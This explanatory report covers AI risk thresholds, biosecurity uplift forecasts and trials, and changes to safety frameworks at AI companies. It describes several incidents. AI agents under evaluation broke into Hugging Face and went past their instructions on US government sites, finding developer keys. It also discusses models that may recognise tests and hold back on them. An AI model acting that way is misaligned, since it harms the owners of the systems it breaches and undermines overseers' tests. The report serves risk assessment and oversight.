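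In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from a threshold down to variables they could measure. Under their sample threshold, a model is too dangerous if it changes attackers' methods so much that defenses cannot keep up, or if it causes a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threats people face. They admit that this wording keeps some of the vagueness they criticized in companies' thresholds, and they intend the network to make it precise.

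As an illustration, "Setting AI Capability Thresholds with Coherent Conditional Risk Models" breaks down the part of the threshold that concerns phishing. The variables include how believable the messages are, how well the AI writes, who the attackers are, how many messages the defenses catch, and how quickly defenders adapt. Another variable, the increase in the number of phishing attacks, has four states and might depend on the availability of AI tools and the quality of detection.

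Defenders can respond in the Berkeley network, which is its most important difference from SaferAI's networks. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a largely automated AI system got 54% of people to click a link, about as many as human experts did, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. In SaferAI's formula, an increase from 12% to 54% at one step would multiply the expected damage by 4.5 if nothing else changed. In the Berkeley network, better detection or faster adaptation could cancel some of that increase, but experts would have to estimate how much.

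The Berkeley group also notes that SaferAI's steps can only succeed or fail, which leaves out partial success. During the test with false estimates, SaferAI's own reviewer had similarly remarked that criminals who get about 60% of the data they wanted can often still extort the victim.

Both projects depend partly on figures from security companies, which Jackson and colleagues warn may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for their products. If these figures put the baseline damage per attack at twice its true value, SaferAI's dollar estimates would double too, but its estimates of how many times AI multiplies the damage would not change. The error would therefore matter most to a company or regulator whose limit is in dollars.

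## Conditional forecasts of biological risk

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so analysts of biological risk have no yearly record to start from like the counts of ransomware attacks that security firms keep. Researchers have instead asked people to forecast the total risk, then to forecast it again assuming that AI has a particular capability.

### The 2025 survey

The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which covered 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology labs and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

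Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised the estimate for each of 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, assuming a test had found that capability in the first quarter of 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting failed experiments. In others, AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a live influenza virus.

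| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would have to keep the weights of their best models private and protect the models against users who try to trick them into helping. Major economies would also require firms that sell made-to-order genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 points that the capability had added, about 90%. That probably overstates how much of AI's own contribution they would remove, because screening orders also stops people who never use AI. The forecast also does not apply where a model this capable is free to download.

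Oddly, the test score raised the forecast risk slightly more than the influenza result did. A high score on a troubleshooting test is worrying mainly because it suggests that AI could help people make viruses, and in the influenza condition AI already does. The difference between the medians may be noise.

Superforecasters and experts gave similar median forecasts, but individual forecasts can still differ widely. When the institute asked 77 people a nearly identical question for a later study, the median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

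### A condition that came true early

Most participants in the 2025 survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The participants had badly misjudged P(capability), but their estimate of P(harm | capability) could still be right. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of such a score by early 2026 at 5%, the risk given that score at 1.5% and the overall risk at 0.3%. By the law of total probability, the risk without that score was about 0.24%. On learning of o3's score, the forecaster should raise the overall forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% without changing any belief about terrorists or laboratories.

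A threshold tied to the test score would have worked despite the bad timing forecasts, since reaching the score would have triggered it. But the safeguards might not have been ready, because a company that expected to need them in 2031 would have had no reason to finish them in 2025.

There are still reasons to doubt the 1.5% estimate. People who expect a capability to arrive in the 2030s may picture an AI system with that decade's other abilities, even if the question gives an earlier date. Also, the later panel of 77 answered after o3 had met the condition, yet its median was only 0.3%. The two medians are not strictly comparable, because the panels had different members and some AI companies had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime. But the difference suggests forecasters either did not know about the score or no longer considered it as significant.

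### A trial in a real laboratory

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a novice could use such advice successfully in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the rest could also use the best language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Participants received no written procedures or training in the techniques.

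Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the true effect could be anything from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. But the assisted group got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

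Part of the problem was getting good answers out of the models, which often gave wrong details on one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the panel of 77 to predict the results before they came out. The panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

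| | Success with internet only | Success with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel's median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small and their differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters are better at such questions. The virologists' largest mistake was to greatly overestimate how well novices would do even without AI. Their medians imply that language models would improve performance by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

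Three months later, 65 of the panel again forecast the risk of an epidemic, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved much closer together. But the forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts, so some of them may have followed the group.

### From an uplift result to a yearly risk

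These panels judged the total risk in one step. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) instead combines estimates of its components. Righetti, who later co-wrote the laboratory trial, considered only attacks in which one person or a very small group starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The estimate excludes accidents, which Parry and colleagues include.

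In the report's scenario, AI passes two tests. In a randomized trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with science or engineering degrees who can make an influenza virus. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates "satisfactory". The table gives Righetti's central estimates before and after AI passes both tests, assuming no new safeguards. The last column is the product of the others.

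| Group | People with the means | Could make a virus | Would avoid being stopped | Would try in a given year, per million able | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.60% → 1.2% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.16% → 3.4% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.05% → 1.0% |

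For the graduates before AI, 20 million × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 people who could carry out an attack. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, the yearly chance of an attack by this group is 0.16%. Adding the three groups gives a yearly chance of 0.81% before AI and 5.7% after. Righetti puts the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic at 20%, so the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. Righetti's simulation, which draws each input from a range, gives 0.15% and 1.0%.

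The imagined trial accounts for only part of that rise. Raising only the graduates' success rate, from 1% to 11%, brings the risk to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups, which brings the risk to 0.69%, and that easier attacks would tempt twice as many people outside the PhD group, which accounts for the rest.

The number of people who would try matters most to the forecast, because the result is proportional to it and hardly anything is known about it. Righetti's range for the biologists is 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. Tests of AI models cannot determine the number, and public records are a poor guide to it because police may never report plots that they stop or that the plotters abandon. Public cases involving the poison ricin in the United States suggest about one attempt every three years, but some experts told Righetti that the true number was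 above ten a year.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. Their median risk estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's figures. But they had read a draft of the report first, so anchoring may explain some of the agreement. Among the experts alone, the median rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, a threefold increase, compared with Righetti's sevenfold increase.

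The actual trial's results would barely change this model's risk estimate. If language models make the graduates 1.4 times as likely to succeed and change nothing else, the risk rises from 0.16% to 0.18%. At the upper end of the trial's range, the risk reaches 0.21%.

Halstead and Righetti applied the same approach to computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy nonprofit GovAI, they asked a small group of security experts and forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the rare exploits that such worms need. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. The respondents disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

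### Where a biological threshold could go

Righetti concludes that passing the two tests would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. But the definition applies to the harm from an event. If yearly averages counted, the 2,000 deaths expected without AI would already meet it.

A company can instead combine the forecasts from Parry and colleagues' panel with a limit on probability. The panel considered a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. Its median forecast probability of a human-caused epidemic was 0.3% if 5% of the novices completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% of those with language models did so and only 5% of the others, and 1.3% if half succeeded. A fivefold increase in the success rate of novices with language models only about doubled the forecast risk, since a would-be attacker faces other obstacles and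 some epidemics would start by accident.

Suppose a company will accept an added risk of up to 0.1 percentage points a year, the limit in the earlier five-level example. Straight lines between the panel's forecasts give the success rate at which the company would reach that limit. The other rows use the same forecasts divided or multiplied by ten.

| Forecasts of risk | Threshold for novices' success with AI |
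|---|---|
| Ten times lower | 50% |
| The panel's medians | 10% |
| Ten times higher | 5.5% |

The company could release a model that enabled nearly half of all novices to do the work if it used the lower forecasts, but the higher ones would require it to act on an improvement too small for any practical trial to detect. A factor of ten is not an extreme disagreement for this panel, because a quarter of its original forecasts were at least 60 times below the median. If the whole curve were that low, no success rate would reach the limit.

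Even the middle threshold would be hard to test. A trial would need more than 400 people in each group, over five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% success rate from a 5% one. It would also have to be repeated often, because the models in their trial are already well behind those now on sale. However, the panel expected only 7% of assisted novices to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

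Tests on a computer are much cheaper than laboratory studies, but their results are very different. Scale AI (2026), a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biological tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so novices may gain more as they learn to use them. Some models might therefore already exceed a threshold based on computer tasks while remaining below one based on laboratory success.

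*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. A threshold tested only on novices could miss this group. In Righetti's figures, science and engineering graduates contribute more than half of the risk once AI has passed both tests.

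Developers still rely on scoring written plans, which is cheaper than testing them in a laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a comparison in which novices wrote plans with help from either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Specialists wrote the scoring criteria, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection used the comparison as one input in judging how much risk Beam would add, and its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage. Righetti's calculation requires a comparison with people who have only the internet, but both groups in Reflection's comparison had an AI model.

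## Revising the model and the threshold as evidence arrives

When the biosecurity panel learned the results of the laboratory trial, some members lowered their forecasts and others did not. They had not agreed beforehand how much the results should change their forecasts. For a test of a single AI model, Bayes' rule determines the size of the change. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is over a capability threshold, and its test wrongly flags 10% of models that are below it. How much a negative result should lower the 20% estimate then depends on the share of models over the threshold that the test catches.

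| Share of over-threshold models the test catches | Chance of being over after a negative result | Chance of being over after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 69% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% |

Of 1,000 models like this one, 200 are over the threshold. Both tests correctly clear 720 of the other 800. The better test also wrongly clears 20 of the 200, so 20 of the 740 models it clears (about 3%) are over the threshold. The worse test wrongly clears 80 of the 200, so 80 of the 800 models it clears (10%) are over the threshold.

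The catch rate is hard to know because testers may prompt a model badly and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A second negative result, from the worse test, would lower the 10% probability to about 5% if the two tests miss models for unrelated reasons. If the model is holding back on both tests, repeating the test leaves the probability at 10%.

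### Which measurement could change the decision

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, within the range experts consider plausible, and recalculates the result. In the three-variable network of capability, attempt and harm, the overall risk was 0.68% and the company tolerated 1%. The ranges below are invented.

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Overall risk | Could it change the decision? |
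|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | 20% | 10–40% | 0.39–1.26% | Yes |
| Attempt, with the capability | 30% | 15–40% | 0.38–0.88% | No |
| Success, with the capability | 10% | 5–25% | 0.38–1.58% | Yes |
| Attempt, without the capability | 10% | 5–20% | 0.64–0.76% | No |
| Success, without the capability | 1% | 0.3–3% | 0.62–0.84% | No |

The company should therefore spend its money on testing the model and on trials of how often people succeed with it. However, changing one input at a time can miss combinations that push the risk over the limit. If attempts with the capability are at 40% and success without it is at 3%, the risk is 1.04%, which is over the limit, although neither change alone would exceed it.

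The value of information is how much a measurement improves the expected outcome. Suppose a model over the threshold would cause $100 million of harm on average, and safeguards costing $30 million would prevent all of it. If there is a 20% chance that the model is over the threshold, the expected harm without safeguards is $20 million, so a company that considered only cost would release it without them. A test lets the company buy safeguards only after a positive result.

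| Test | Expected cost of safeguards | Expected harm from missed models | Total | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | $20 million | none |
| Catches 60% | $6 million | $8 million | $14 million | $6 million |
| Catches 90% | $7.8 million | $2 million | $9.8 million | $10.2 million |
| Never wrong | $6 million | $0 | $6 million | $14 million |

A test is worth nothing if every possible result leads to the same decision. If the company had started with a 2% chance that the model was over the threshold, a positive result from the 90% test would raise it only to about 16%. Safeguards are worthwhile only above 30%, so the company would release the model without them whatever the test result.

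### Scoring forecasts of things that rarely happen

Much of the network still comes from experts, whose conditional forecasts are hard to check. A forecast of the risk given some capability can be scored only if that capability arrives. If a panel judges 13 capabilities and two arrive in time, nobody can score the forecasts for the other 11. The two that arrive may also be unrepresentative, since they were probably the easiest to build. Forecasts about a release have a similar problem, because a company that releases a model never finds out what would have happened if it hadn't.

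Scoring forecasts of rare events is slow even when the condition holds. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and an observer considers them equally credible. After ten years without a catastrophe, the observer's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 48%. If the first forecaster is right, it would take about 200 years, on average, for the record to favor that forecaster by 20 to 1. Even then, the second forecaster's average Brier score would be expected to be worse by less than 0.0001.

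Analysts can instead score forecasts of intermediate steps, as Parry and colleagues did when they asked their panel to predict the laboratory trial. They can also use conditional questions that resolve within weeks, such as whether a company will restrict its next model if that model passes a certain test. Skill at these questions may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes, but a forecaster who does badly on them deserves less trust.

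Analysts can also check whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. Suppose a forecaster puts a yearly risk at 0.3% and gives a 10% chance of a high score on an upcoming test. The forecaster says a high score would raise the estimate to 1.2% and a lower score would reduce it to 0.2%. These figures are coherent, because 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.3. If the high score arrives and the forecaster still says 0.3%, either the conditional forecast was careless or the forecaster has learned something else, so the analyst should ask why the estimate didn't change. This check doesn't require waiting for a catastrophe, but it tests only consistency, not accuracy.

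### What an incident should change

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them one workload at a time. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

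If a risk model already included such break-ins, the incident should raise their estimated frequency. The size of the increase depends on how much evidence supported the old estimate. Suppose analysts had expected one break-in every ten years, and one happened in the first year. If their estimate carried as much weight as 100 years of data, the new rate is 11 in 101 years, about 9% higher. If it carried as much weight as ten years of data, the rate nearly doubles, to 2 in 11 years.

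A yearly incident rate is a poor measure, though, when companies run more agents every month. A rate per million agent runs would be better, but outsiders rarely know the number of runs. Better monitoring can also make incidents seem more frequent. If monitoring used to catch 30% of incidents and now catches 90%, reports will triple even if the agents behave as before. OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover every run that used tools, and the company has since expanded it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published that September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. They are useful descriptions of what can go wrong, but they should not be converted into a rate of one incident a month.

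More importantly, the risk model may have had no pathway for the incident. In the three-variable network, harm requires an attempted attack, and SaferAI's networks start from the number of human attackers. The analyst then has to add a variable for harmful actions that nobody requested. The Hugging Face attack also happened during an evaluation, so safeguards that a threshold triggered only at release would have come too late.

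An analyst can estimate whether an incident calls for a new rate or a new structure. Suppose the existing network gave an event like this a 0.1% chance per year, and the analyst had allowed a 5% chance that the network was missing a pathway that would make it 20% likely. After the event, the chance of a missing pathway is

0.05 × 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 91%

Smaller incidents can provide the same kind of warning. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, and it paused training again. Agents found developer keys for government data in one case and reposted public information elsewhere on the internet in another (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Neither case appeared to expose anything nonpublic. An analyst could treat such cases as precursors,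 as the nuclear industry treats its near misses. If they all came from the same training flaw, they would be weaker evidence about the overall rate than the same number of unrelated incidents.

### Anthropic's if-then policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It tied capability levels to safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic had difficulty applying the policy's AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) stated on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Ruling it out required judgments "more subjective than we would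 like".

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, led the rewrite. Williams and Freund describe the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stricter future ones into industry-wide recommendations. It also promised a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report covering the overall risk from its models and its reasons for going ahead with them.

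The new version also removed AI R&D-4. The remaining threshold was a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, the old policy had required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks. Version 3.0 only recommends a "strong argument" at the higher threshold. Removing AI R&D-4 looks bad two weeks after Anthropic admitted it could hardly rule out that a model had crossed it, although a rewrite this large must have been under way for some time.

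Anthropic mainly argued that one company cannot keep total risk low by stopping alone. If Anthropic paused while others continued, it said, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a threshold had been crossed could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the update but came to view it more favorably. They reasoned that openly dropping a promise is better than leaving one in place that Anthropic would not follow. The old promise to pause had an escape clause, which at first applied only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, so they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

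Some critics still worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have warned the public in a way that a report cannot. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic would be judging its own work, and independent reviewers would check it only in narrow circumstances. Other critics complained that the company had let people believe its commitment to pause was firmer than it was. That complaint seems fair, because a condition in a footnote does little to correct a widespread impression.

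Anthropic kept revising the policy. In version 3.1, in April, it clarified that the AI research threshold meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. It also stated that it remained free to pause. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3.

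The threshold for AI research was still disputed in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two documents that Anthropic published days later. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

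This early declaration somewhat supports Anthropic's argument about incentives. Under version 3.0, meeting the AI research threshold committed the company only to pursuing the relevant goals on its roadmap, so declaring the threshold met added few obligations. But this also means the threshold by itself did little to reduce risk. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but outsiders could not have used the published policy to predict when Anthropic would.

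### OpenAI's move toward safety cases

OpenAI was meanwhile adding requirements. After its second pause, it argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an organized, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior.

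A capability threshold requires a company to act once there is evidence of danger, or at least once it cannot rule danger out, whereas a safety case requires evidence of safety before the company may continue. If tests are inconclusive, a poorly written threshold lets the company proceed, while a safety case should stop it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. These protections cover the period before release, which mattered in the Hugging Face attack.

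Safety cases still need a risk limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Safety cases also depend on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that monitoring catches an agent given that it has escaped its test environment. If a company stated these probabilities in its safety case, reviewers could check them for coherence.

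### Would numbers have helped?

Explicit probabilities would have made Anthropic's February statement clearer. "Increasingly difficult" to rule out could mean a 2% or a 30% chance that the model was over the threshold. The definition was also unclear about whether doubling progress referred to capabilities or productivity, and whether the threshold applied to present or future models. Probabilities would not have resolved those ambiguities, but a clarity test might have exposed them.

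Numbers would also help readers follow the August Risk Report. One heading describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", but the headings for the four supporting claims use only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose each piece alone would reduce a 50% chance to 30%. Four independent pieces would reduce it to about 3%, while four that share the same weakness would leave it at 30%. Because the headings use only words, readers can't easily tell how much independence the conclusion assumes.

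People can manipulate probabilities as easily as words. If an estimate multiplies four factors, lowering each by 15% cuts the result almost in half, and a reviewer might accept each factor as only a little low. The incentive Anthropic described would also remain, since a company that must buy expensive safeguards if its estimate reaches 1% has a reason to estimate 0.9%.

If a company publishes its estimates as numbers, others can later check them for bias. Suppose it publishes estimates of ten inputs that are later measured, and nine of the measured values imply more risk than the estimates did. If the company's errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of nine or more on the dangerous side would be about 1%. This check isn't possible when the estimates are words like "unlikely". It also requires the company to publish its inputs before the results are in,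 and it can't detect bias in inputs that are never measured.

### Keeping up with the models

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A panel working part-time can take a month to produce a risk model, and at that rate of doubling, time horizons grow by about a fifth in a month. SaferAI took eight weeks to question human experts about ransomware, long enough for growth of about 40%. Questioning them about all nine of its scenarios at the same pace, one after another, would take nearly a year and a half, and time horizons would grow about 24-fold.

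Longer time horizons do not raise every risk in proportion, but estimates made for one model need updating before the next full study. The best way to save time is to ask experts in advance about a range of capability levels, including levels that no model has reached. When a new test result arrives, the company can look up the estimates for that level. It needs a new panel only if the model exceeds the highest level covered or the world's defenses have changed. Simulated experts could provide interim estimates until the human panel finishes.

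Anthropic has already had trouble keeping to a testing schedule. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing the tests. That was a sensible reason, but time horizons now more than triple in six months. The original policy also had a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in scale, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently predict a model's capabilities that far ahead.

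### Rules for changing the rules

A company needs to be able to revise a threshold, because its first estimates will be wrong. If it can do so whenever a threshold becomes inconvenient, though, the threshold no longer limits anything. The solution is to agree in advance on what will trigger a revision and who has to approve it. Such rules might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A model scores above the highest level the experts judged | Apply the strictest safeguards until a panel has judged a higher level |
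| An incident occurs that the risk model considered nearly impossible | Search for a missing pathway, with extra safeguards in the meantime |
| New estimates put the risk below the threshold over the limit | Lower the threshold immediately |
| New estimates suggest that the threshold is too strict | Raise it only with outside approval, and only for models not yet tested |
| Six months pass without a review | Lower the threshold by one level until the review is complete |

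The rules make tightening easier than loosening because the company already has a commercial reason to loosen. The drawback is that an overly strict threshold may delay useful products for months. Applying a higher threshold only to future models stops the company from raising it to suit a result it has just seen. Under the last rule, the company bears the burden of delay instead of the public.

Some existing rules already include parts of this approach. In 2025 Anthropic committed to reviewing its capability thresholds whenever it adopted a new set of required safeguards. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes a newer rule from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Under this rule, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anyone with access to the company's records could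 check whether it had followed the rule. Fourteen days is too short for a study like SaferAI's, but the period of 60 days or more that Amodei also mentions would be just long enough.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI becomes. These limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. The passage Reece quotes gives no way to measure that confidence, so it would be hard to object to a particular change.

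Companies should also keep the old versions of their rules and the predictions behind them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does this for the company's safety goals. In February, Anthropic aimed to have an automated method by January 2027 that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as outside participants in its bug bounty program had. It had "moderate confidence" in meeting that goal and finished in October. If it had given a probability for each goal on the roadmap, such as 60% for this one, the results would gradually show how well the company predicts its own progress.
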